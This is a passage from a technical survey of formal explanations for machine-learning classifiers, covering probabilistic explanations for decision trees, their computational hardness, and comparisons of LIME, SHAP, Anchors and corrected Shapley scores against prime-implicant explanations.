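- P2 needs x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x4 = 1, which has a probability of 1/8.
- P3 needs x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, which has a probability of 1/4.

The sum is 5/8, as in the table. When some values are more likely than others, the same method works with probabilities in place of shares. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), it also works if the explanation uses the ranges on the instance's path instead of exact values.

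For a forest, where adding up paths does not work, a program can estimate the probability by drawing random inputs that match the fixed features and counting how many get the predicted class. By a standard bound, about 26,500 samples are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many features the model has. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses sampling and approximate counting for random forests and for neural networks with binary weights. Anchors, a method that treats the classifier as a black box, also estimates such a probability by sampling.

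### Why good sets are hard to find

Checking a given set of features is easy for a decision tree, but choosing one is hard. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló, Romero and Subercaseaux prove that, for every fixed δ above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a smallest probabilistic explanation unless P = NP. This was already known for δ = 1. For lower values, they add features to the tree so that sets that made the prediction certain in the original tree now reach δ, while sets that fell slightly short of certainty now miss it.

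Their second result is that no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a minimal probabilistic explanation either, if δ can be any value. This is more surprising, because the removal algorithm finds minimal explanations quickly when δ is 1. The proof starts from a problem about a list of clauses, each an "or" of at most two conditions, and values for some of the variables. The problem is to decide whether some of these values can be erased without lowering the expected number of true clauses, if the variables without values are random. They show that this is NP-hard and build trees in which the probability of class 1 equals the expected share of true clauses. The proof needs δ to vary from problem to problem, and they leave open whether finding a minimal explanation is hard for any fixed δ below 1.

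These results do not apply to two kinds of tree. In the first, each subtree shares at most a constant number of features with the rest of the tree, the condition that also makes shortest explanations easy to find. A program can then work up from the leaves, recording at each node the best probability for every number of fixed features and every choice of which shared features to fix. With at most three shared features, there are at most eight such choices per node. This gives a smallest explanation, which is also minimal.

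The second kind is monotone trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the class from 1 to 0. Single removals are again enough to prove that a set is minimal. Suppose the predicted class is 1. Fixing a feature at 0 can never raise the probability of class 1, so a set that passes the single-removal test contains only features with the value 1. Fixing more of those features can never lower the probability, so if removing one feature takes it below the threshold, removing others as well cannot bring it back up. The argument for class 0 is the same with the values swapped. The tree in the running example is monotone, so the test works on it even though fixing more features can sometimes lower the probability. Whether smallest explanations are also easy to find for monotone trees is an open question.

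### Sets from which no single feature can go

Izza and colleagues require only local minimality, meaning that a set of features reaches δ but removing any single feature brings the probability below δ. To find such a set, they run the removal algorithm with a different check, freeing a feature if the probability stays at or above δ.

A single pass through the features can leave a redundant one, although *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* presents the algorithm as a single pass. For example, suppose the algorithm explains (1,0,1,1) at δ = 0.6 and tries the features in the order x4, x3, x2, x1. Freeing x4 or x3 at the start would lower the probability to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps both, then frees x2 and x1 and returns {x3, x4}. But x3 alone now gives 5/8, so x4 is redundant. Repeating the pass until nothing changes solves this and still takes polynomial time. The implementation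 also makes the problem less likely by first trying the features whose removal lowers the probability least, which gives a single feature in this example.

The order can affect the explanation's length even when the result is truly minimal. Izza and colleagues give a tree with three features and an instance for which, at δ = 0.7, one order produces a set of two features and another produces a set of one.

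To find a smallest set, the 2022 paper uses a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic. The choice of which features to free determines the number of matching inputs on each path. The solver frees as many features as possible while keeping at least a share δ of all matching inputs on paths to the predicted class.

Izza and colleagues tested both methods on Interpretable AI trees with at most 16 tests per path, explaining up to 500 instances from each data set. They call the probability in the definition "precision" and treat all combinations of values as equally likely. The table shows the results for locally minimal sets.

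| Data set | Features, δ = 1 | Features, δ = 0.95 | Features, δ = 0.9 | Average precision, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 95.2% |
| dermatology | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 98.8% |
| kr-vs-kp (chess) | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 95.4% |
| letter | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 97.8% |
| soybean | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 98.2% |
| spambase | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 92.2% |
| texture | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 99.4% |

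The quick method's explanations were on average at most 0.2 features longer than the smallest ones, and between 96.4% and 100% of them were minimal, depending on the data set and δ. It took at most about 0.01 seconds per explanation, while the exact method's solver averaged between 0.35 and 18 seconds. On instances from the letter data set whose full explanations had more than seven features, the solver averaged 220 seconds at δ = 0.95.

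Relaxing the guarantee shortened explanations only slightly for most of these trees. At δ = 0.95, explanations lost less than one feature on average on six of the seven data sets, but on spambase their length fell by half. Among instances with more than seven features in their full explanation, which most need shortening, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.1 on spambase but only from 8.9 to 8.7 on letter.

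### Approximation and averaging

Exact answers are hard to find in general, so researchers have looked for good approximations, but Kozachinskiy's result leaves little hope of finding them for trees. Subercaseaux and colleagues instead relaxed δ itself, accepting a set that is smallest for some level between δ − ε and δ + ε. A bank customer who asks for an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants would hardly mind if it held for 94.9997%.

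Allowing δ to vary within a small range makes the problem tractable for linear classifiers but not for trees. In a linear classifier with uniform inputs, one can rank the features by how strongly each supports the prediction and fix them in that order. The probability is hard to compute exactly but easy to estimate by sampling. The algorithm picks δ at random from the allowed range, so a tiny sampling error is unlikely to affect the answer. The difficulty for a tree is choosing which features to fix, not computing the probability. Features in a tree have no comparable ranking because how useful one is depends on which others are fixed, and a small change in δ does not alter that.

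Averaging over instances changes the problem more. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study global explanations, which are single sets of features for the whole classifier. A set's score is the probability that a random instance and a second input, drawn at random to match it on those features, get the same class. Unlike the probability for one instance, this score never falls when the set grows.

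In the running tree, adding x2 to {x3} lowers the probability for (1,0,1,1) from 0.625 to 0.5, but raises the average over all sixteen instances from about 0.58 to 0.66. In any group of inputs that agree on the fixed features, let p be the share with class 1. Two random members of the group have the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². Splitting the group by another feature can make one part more mixed, but it never lowers the average of this probability.

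Checking single removals is therefore enough again, and Bassan and colleagues prove that a minimal global explanation of a tree can be found in polynomial time. If the inputs come from a fixed data set, they can also find an explanation within a constant factor of the smallest size, even for neural networks and tree ensembles.

Koriche and Bounia object that a data set with many features covers a negligible share of the possible inputs, so a set of features that fits the data well may miss how the classifier works. They also point out that adding the best feature at each step can overlook features that are only useful together. If the class is 1 exactly when x1 and x2 differ, either feature alone leaves the score at 1/2, while the pair raises it to 1. Their algorithm queries the classifier on chosen inputs and searches for such interactions directly. With high probability, it finds a set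 of at most k features whose score is within ε of the best. Its running time grows quickly with k. For five yes-or-no features and ε = 0.1, one factor in the bound on the running time is 10 billion.

These are the strongest positive results so far, but they apply to global explanations rather than explanations of individual predictions. By symmetry, each of the four features in the running tree has the same global score when taken alone. A global explanation cannot show that (1,0,1,1) got class 1 because of x3 and x4.

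### When the assumed distribution is wrong

A full guarantee holds under any distribution of inputs, but a probabilistic one can fail completely if the assumed distribution is wrong. In the linear example, suppose that each of the 999 minor features is 1 only a tenth of the time. The total weight then averages about 1,100, well short of 1,250, and the explanation is almost always wrong, even though it seemed almost certain to hold under the assumed distribution.

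Assuming uniform inputs is particularly poor for numerical features with a long range. If prior offences are uniform from 0 to 38, ages are uniform from 18 to 96, and half of inputs include juvenile crimes, the tree that predicts reoffending answers "yes" for 90.5% of inputs. This is mainly because 35 of the 39 possible numbers of prior offences are at least four. So at δ = 0.9, the empty set explains every "yes" prediction.

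At δ = 0.95, age alone is a minimal explanation of the prediction for the 25-year-old with two prior offences, with a probability of 97.4%. His two prior offences alone give a probability of only 10.1%, although the full explanation needs them. If 60% of the 25-year-olds in the data had at most one prior offence and no juvenile crimes, the tree would predict "no" for that 60%, and the explanation based on age would hold for only 40% of the 25-year-olds.

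Small errors in the assumed distribution weaken the guarantee less. If no matching input is more than r times as likely as assumed, the prediction changes with probability at most r(1 − δ). For δ = 0.95 and r = 4, this bound is 20%. But calculating r requires knowing the true distribution, and *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* acknowledges that such distributions are not readily available.

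Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, learn the distribution from data instead. They use probabilistic circuits, which can represent dependence between features and still allow exact calculations. They maximise the classifier's expected score rather than the probability that the class stays the same. The expected score distinguishes a confident prediction from one barely above the threshold. For a tree whose leaves give only a class, the two measures are equal and efficient to compute. Learning the distribution is a clear improvement on assuming uniform inputs, since unlikely combinations of values get little weight. The result still depends on how well the circuit fits, especially for unusual instances, where there is little data to learn from.

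Using the recorded cases directly avoids fitting a model, but each feature that an explanation fixes leaves fewer matching records. Once the instance is the only matching record left, the probability is 1 whatever the tree does with other inputs. A person's exact income and date of birth could then "explain" any decision about them, because nobody else in the data shares both.

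## Comparison with LIME, SHAP and Anchors

Most people who explain predictions use general-purpose tools rather than prime implicants. LIME, SHAP and Anchors are among the best known of these tools. LIME and SHAP are feature-attribution methods, which give each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction, while Anchors produces a short rule. All three can work without knowledge of a model's inner structure, because they need only its outputs for chosen inputs. SHAP is probably the most popular. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) quotes a count of more than 34,000 citations of the original SHAP paper by May 2025.

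### What each method computes

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It belongs to a large class of tools that, as Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, describe them, first perturb the instance and then build an interpretable approximation. LIME works as follows:

1. It creates many random variations of the instance and records the model's output for each.
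2. It gives each variation a weight, which is lower the further the variation is from the instance.
3. It fits a linear function of a few features to the weighted outputs and returns the coefficients.

The result depends on how quickly the weights fall. For the instance (1,0,1,1) in the running tree, we describe each variation by which features keep the instance's values. If all sixteen inputs have equal weight, a feature's coefficient is the average output when it keeps its value minus the average when it changes. This gives 3/8 for x1, x3 and x4, and −3/8 for x2. So x1 looks as important as x3 and x4, although the only prime-implicant explanation is {x3, x4}. If each changed feature instead divides a variation's weight by nine, the coefficients become 0.02 for x1, −0.17 for x2, and 0.82 for x3 and x4. Both linear functions are the best fit for their weights, but neither guarantees anything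 about the class.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), published by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the features. Let a(S) be the model's average output over inputs that have the instance's values on the features in S. With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ a(S ∪ {i}) − a(S) ],

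where the sum is over all sets S that do not contain i. There is a simpler way to think of this. Fix the features one at a time in a random order, and note how much the average output changes when feature i's turn comes. The score is the mean of that change over all possible orders. The scores of all the features add up to the model's output for the instance minus its overall average.

For x1 at (1,0,1,1), with all inputs equally likely, only three of the eight sets contribute:

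| S | a(S) | a(S with x1 added) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7/16 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 9/192 |
| {x3} | 5/8 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 2/192 |
| {x4} | 5/8 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 2/192 |

The other five sets contain x2, or both x3 and x4. Once x2 is fixed at 0, x1 no longer matters, and once x3 and x4 are fixed at 1, the class is certain. The same calculation for every feature gives these scores:

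| Instance | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1,1) | 13/192 | −27/192 | 61/192 | 61/192 | 9/16 |
| (1,1,1,1) | 9/64 | 9/64 | 9/64 | 9/64 | 9/16 |

At (1,0,1,1), x3 and x4 have the highest scores, but x1 and x2 also have nonzero scores, even though neither occurs in any prime-implicant explanation. At (1,1,1,1), the four scores are equal and, like explanatory importance, do not show that {x1, x2} and {x3, x4} are each sufficient.

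### Exact Shapley values for trees

Computing Shapley values directly takes 2ⁿ averages, so tools for general models usually estimate them by sampling. For trees, Lundberg and colleagues developed an exact method, TreeSHAP. It relies on the fact that the average output of a tree is a sum over paths, and that the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values. The program can therefore score each path separately and add up the results. For (1,0,1,1), the three paths to class 1 contribute the following, in units of 1/192:

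| Feature | P1 | P2 | P3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −56 | 45 | 24 | 13 |
| x2 | 0 | 45 | −72 | −27 |
| x3 | 16 | 45 | 0 | 61 |
| x4 | 16 | 45 | 0 | 61 |

The instance follows P2, so all four of its features make that path more likely. The negative numbers come from P1 and P3, which the instance's values rule out because P1 requires x1 = 0 and P3 requires x2 = 1. A path with d features still has 2ᵈ sets, but sets of the same size have the same weight, so TreeSHAP keeps only a running total for each size. Its running time grows with the number of leaves times the square of the tree's depth.

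TreeSHAP also needs a rule for nodes whose feature is not fixed. One version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each. The running tree was grown from all sixteen inputs, so every branch gets half and the scores are those in the table. But when features are correlated, this version can give different scores for trees that compute the same function. Take a tree for "x1 and x2", and suppose that 40% of the training examples have both features at 1, 40% have neither, 10% have only x1, and 10% have only x2. For the instance (1,1), a tree that tests x1 first gives x1 a score of 0.45 and x2 a score of 0.15. A tree that tests x2 first reverses these scores. Another version averages the tree's outputs over a set of background examples, so its scores do not depend on the tree's structure.

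### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin followed LIME with Anchors in 2018. An anchor is a high-precision rule whose conditions are true of the instance. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) defines precision as the probability of the predicted class among inputs that meet the rule, the same quantity as in a probabilistic explanation. Anchors works without access to the model's internals, so it estimates precision by sampling inputs that meet a candidate rule. It looks for a rule whose precision is at least τ with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. To avoid wasting samples, it uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm that concentrates sampling on the candidates whose precisions cannot yet be told apart.

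For (1,0,1,1) with uniform inputs and τ = 0.95, the shortest anchor is "x3 = 1 and x4 = 1", which is also the prime-implicant explanation. No rule that omits either condition has a precision above 3/4. On larger models, the two kinds of explanation can differ a lot.

| Method | Question it answers | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which simple linear function best fits the model near this instance? | nothing about the class |
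| SHAP | How much does fixing this feature move the average output, over all orders of fixing features? | if exact, the scores add up to the output minus the average |
| Anchors | Which few conditions make this class very likely? | a minimum precision, with a stated confidence, for the inputs it samples |
| Prime-implicant explanation | Which conditions make this class certain, with none to spare? | the class, for every input that meets the conditions |

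### Tests against exact answers

In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva checked how often explanations from LIME and Anchors are sufficient sets. Their paper, *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, begins with a small boosted model that classifies animals. For a pit viper, Anchors returned the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same data set also fits this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

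Their main experiment used XGBoost models with 50 trees per class and a depth of three, trained on five data sets. They explained every distinct instance with both tools, then used a solver to search for an input that fitted the explanation but got another class. LIME returns scores, so they set it to select as many features as a prime-implicant explanation for the same instance contained. The table shows how often the selected features were insufficient, and how often they were sufficient but included a superfluous feature.

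| Data set | LIME: not sufficient | LIME: superfluous | Anchors: not sufficient | Anchors: superfluous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 61.3% | 7.9% | 80.5% | 1.6% |
| lending | 24.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| recidivism | 94.1% | 4.6% | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| compas | 71.9% | 20.6% | 84.4% | 1.7% |
| german credit | 85.3% | 14.6% | 99.7% | 0.2% |

Except on the lending data, most explanations from LIME and Anchors did not guarantee the prediction. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads them as guarantees, but neither tool is designed to provide one. LIME's highest-scoring features need not be sufficient, and a rule with 99.9% precision would meet Anchors' precision requirement but still fail this test. The counterexample could also be an input that never occurs in practice. Anchors' rules were much shorter, averaging 2.2 features on the german credit data, compared with 9.0 for the prime-implicant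 explanations and 6.3 for the shortest explanations.

The solver could also repair a faulty explanation. It ran the removal algorithm but tried to free the features outside the heuristic explanation first, so the result tended to keep more of the original conditions. For the pit viper, this gave a rule with six conditions, including two of Anchors' four, no milk and no fins.

Narodytska and colleagues tested whether Anchors meets its own precision threshold, τ. They trained neural networks with binary weights on three of the same data sets and generated anchors for 300 instances from each, with τ set to 0.95. Anchors estimated an average precision of about 0.99. The researchers then encoded each network as a logical formula and used an approximate counting program to estimate the share of inputs meeting the rule that got the predicted class. They repeated the count using only nearby inputs,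 which differed from the instance in at most half of the features outside the rule.

| Data set | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On the adult data, the counted precision was therefore about 0.65 on average. The paper reports average gaps but not the share of rules that fell below 0.95. Part of each gap may also arise because the count weights all combinations of feature values equally, while Anchors uses the training data to create its samples. The results show that a stated precision of 0.99 can be far off for a different distribution, but they don't show how much of the error comes from Anchors' sampling.

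These are early results, each for one kind of model and a few data sets. Later studies have looked more at attributions and found similar disagreements. In an example from *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, both LIME and SHAP gave a score to a person's relationship status, which was irrelevant to the prediction, and did not identify education as the most important feature by the paper's measure. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, report that the SHAP tool's estimates had little or no correlation with exact Shapley values in their earlier experiments, but they mainly argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead.

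### Can exact Shapley values mislead?

Marques-Silva and Huang use a tree with four yes-or-no features that predicts class 1 only if x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. The instance has all four features at 0, so its class is 0. Fixing x2, x3 and x4 at 0 guarantees this class whatever x1 is, and changing any one of them in this instance would change the class. The only prime-implicant explanation is {x2, x3, x4}, so x1 is irrelevant. Yet x1 has a Shapley value of 33/192, which is larger in magnitude than the −23/192 each of the other three features gets.

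To see how common such cases are, they checked every function of four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same class. The table shows their results by function and the corresponding shares of the 1,048,544 instances.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
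| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The percentages are higher for functions than for instances because each function has sixteen instances and is counted if any one of them shows the problem. SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for one instance in ten, and the extreme case in the paper's example is rare. Most real models are not random functions of four features, so neither column measures how often a SHAP user would encounter the problem.

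*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* gives better evidence on that point because it examines two published decision trees. One is the meningitis tree, in which age and zone alone can guarantee a diagnosis. For 151 of its 768 possible inputs, or about 20%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. This percentage again counts all combinations equally, however few patients have them. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found a milder result on another data set, parity5+5, where the only irrelevant feature scored lower than several relevant ones. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features, there are functions for which the ranking is wrong.

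A relevant feature can also have a SHAP score of zero because its effects cancel out. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with a regression tree that outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x2 = 0 and 3/2 if x2 = 1. For the instance (1,1), x1 = 1 guarantees the output whatever the value of x2. Fixing x1 first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, but fixing it after x2 lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. These two changes cancel, so x1 scores 0, while x2 scores 1/4.

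Some of the critics' other examples are less convincing because they average numeric class labels. If the classes are labelled 0, 1, 4 and 7, relabelling them changes the Shapley values without changing which class is predicted for any input. SHAP users can avoid this by explaining the probability of one class. The regression tree and the two-class examples do not have this weakness. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism beyond two-class classifiers to models whose output cannot jump when the input changes slightly.

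### Two different quantities

One can reply that average contribution and logical relevance are different quantities, so a disagreement between them does not show that either is wrong. In the tree with four features, class 1 occurs only when x1 is 0, so learning that x1 is 0 doubles the chance of class 1 from 3/16 to 3/8. The positive score of x1 correctly shows that its value favoured class 1, although the other three features then ruled that class out.

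Shapley values count changes in the average output even when the features considered do not guarantee the prediction, while prime implicants ignore those changes. Adding a feature to a sufficient set has no effect because the set already fixes the output. Adding an irrelevant feature, one that appears in no prime-implicant explanation, never makes an insufficient set sufficient, because every sufficient set contains a prime-implicant explanation that does not include that feature. The Shapley value of an irrelevant feature therefore comes entirely from changes in the average output when it is added to sets that remain insufficient.

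Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate part of this reply. They argue that the opposite sign does not excuse the score of x1, since x1 plays no part in either fixing the prediction at 0 or changing it. They also point out that early supporters of Shapley values promised a contribution of 0 for any feature with "no influence on the prediction". The mathematical condition behind that phrase requires a score of zero only if adding the feature never changes the average output, whichever other features are fixed. Adding x1 sometimes does change it, so the score does not break the rule. But a reader who takes "the prediction" to mean the class of this one instance would expect zero.

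Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, who were outside this group, had already warned about the mismatch in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). They found that the cooperative game used to define these scores does not match their proposed uses, and advised against using the scores except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

The criticism is a strong warning about how to interpret SHAP scores. A nonzero score does not show that a feature helped to guarantee the prediction, and a score of zero does not show that one can ignore the feature. The stronger claim, that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed", depends on accepting relevance as the standard. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading if it does not respect relevance, but somebody who wants to know how the average output changes has no reason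 to accept that definition.

### Scores based on sufficient sets

For those who want scores to respect relevance, the critics propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the average output a(S) with a function that equals 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) note in *The Explanation Game* that game theorists have measured voting power this way since 1954, with a coalition of voters that either wins or loses. If one fixes the features one at a time in random order, a feature's corrected score is the probability that fixing it first makes the set sufficient.

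An irrelevant feature never does this, so it scores 0. A relevant feature does so in at least one order, namely when the other members of a prime-implicant explanation come immediately before it and everything else comes after, so its score is positive. The corrected scores for the earlier examples are:

| Example | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running tree, (1,0,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
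| Running tree, (1,1,1,1) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marques-Silva and Huang's tree, (0,0,0,0) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The correction fixes the problem with irrelevant features, but at (1,1,1,1) the scores still do not show which pairs are sufficient. No list of one number per feature could show this for every function, since functions with different sufficient combinations of features can have the same list.

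Corrected scores also do not depend on the numbers assigned to the classes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev proved that these scores are the same for any two trees that compute the same function. Exact Shapley values share this property if the input distribution is fixed, but the version of TreeSHAP that uses branch shares does not.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) studies several replacements for the average output and outlines a simple change to the SHAP tool that corrects some of its problems. One obvious replacement is to count each output as 1 if it matches the instance's output and 0 otherwise, and average those values. In the regression example, this gives x1 a score of 1/2 and x2 a score of 0. With two classes, however, it can only reverse the signs of the scores, so the irrelevant feature in Marques-Silva and Huang's tree would still rank first.

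Other scores start from the list of prime-implicant explanations. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) scores a feature by the share of explanations that contain it, which Audemard and colleagues call explanatory importance. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) proposes three scores, two based on the theory of voting power and one on a measure of causal strength. It shows that each is the only score with a certain set of desirable properties, and that all three withstand attacks that fool LIME and SHAP. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) also draws on indices of voting power.

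The choice among these scores can reverse a ranking of features. The table compares three scores for the earlier tree, which predicts class 1 if x1 is 1, or if x2 and at least one of x3 to x12 are 1, on an instance in which every feature is 1. The scores are explanatory importance, the corrected SHAP score and the Deegan–Packel index, a voting measure that splits one point equally among the features of each explanation and then averages over the explanations.

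| Feature | Explanatory importance | Deegan–Packel | Corrected SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| x2 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| each of x3 to x12 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Although x1 is sufficient by itself, only the corrected SHAP score ranks it first. Fixing features in a random order gives more credit to x1 because x1 guarantees the prediction as soon as it is fixed, unless x2 and one of its partners were fixed earlier.

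### Computing the corrected scores

Corrected scores are harder to compute exactly than ordinary SHAP scores. Létoffé and colleagues say that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for them, and that the fast methods for ordinary scores do not work for them. Their tool, nuSHAP, therefore samples random orders of the features. This works well for a single tree, where one search checks whether a set of features is sufficient.

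For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, such as the training data. It was compared with SHAP on 11 data sets, using 50 instances from each of ten and 20 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and compares the five highest-ranked features, with most of the weight on the first few. The ranges below cover rankings of the SHAP scores both with and without their signs.

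| Model | Data sets | Average agreement between SHAP and nuSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2 | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0.31 to 0.53 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3 | 0.19 to 0.42 |
| Boosted trees | 3 | 0.05 to 0.43 |
| Neural network | 1 | 0.00 |

Létoffé and colleagues' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools fits the neural network and some of the boosted trees, but not the decision trees, where the rankings mostly agreed. SHAP scores could only be estimated for the larger models, so some of the disagreement there may be due to sampling error rather than a difference between the two definitions.

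Low agreement does not show which tool is better. With nuSHAP, as with other methods that rely on recorded cases, a set of features can look sufficient just because few cases match it, so a score of 0 does not prove that a feature is irrelevant. nuSHAP averaged 49 seconds per image on MNIST, compared with 281 for SHAP, and at most 4.5 seconds on the other data sets. The proposal is still under development. Marques-Silva presented it in an invited talk in July 2026 (*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*).

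### What attributions offer that prime implicants do not

SHAP and LIME scores can be positive or negative. At (1,0,1,1), x2 has a negative score, which means that its value counted against class 1. The explanation {x3, x4} cannot show this. Such information is useful to somebody who gets a loan despite a poor credit history and wants to know what nearly led to a refusal. Corrected SHAP scores lose this information because they are never negative, since adding a feature can make an insufficient set sufficient but cannot make a sufficient set insufficient.

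Attributions also show how much each feature matters. In the linear classifier whose first feature far outweighs each of the other 999, a prime-implicant explanation lists the first feature and 250 others as if they were equally important. With uniform inputs, the first feature has a Shapley value of almost 1/2, and the values of the other 999 sum to almost 0. The corrected score gives the first feature 0.75 and each of the others 0.00025. For a regression tree that predicts a price, SHAP scores are amounts of money that add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. A prime-implicant explanation would only list which features fix the exact predicted price.

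The greatest practical advantage of attributions is that they work on models for which exact reasoning is too slow. TreeSHAP is fast on a forest or a boosted model because it explains the model's total, which is a sum over trees, so it can score each tree separately and add the results. In the forest of three trees in which x1 gives one vote to each side, the scores for x1 cancel out, and only x2 gets credit for the share of votes. A prime-implicant explanation must establish that the total stays on the same side of a threshold for every input that matches the explanation, and checking this is coNP-complete. For a large neural network, even a solver may not finish this check in a reasonable time, while LIME and Anchors need only enough outputs from the network to make their estimates.
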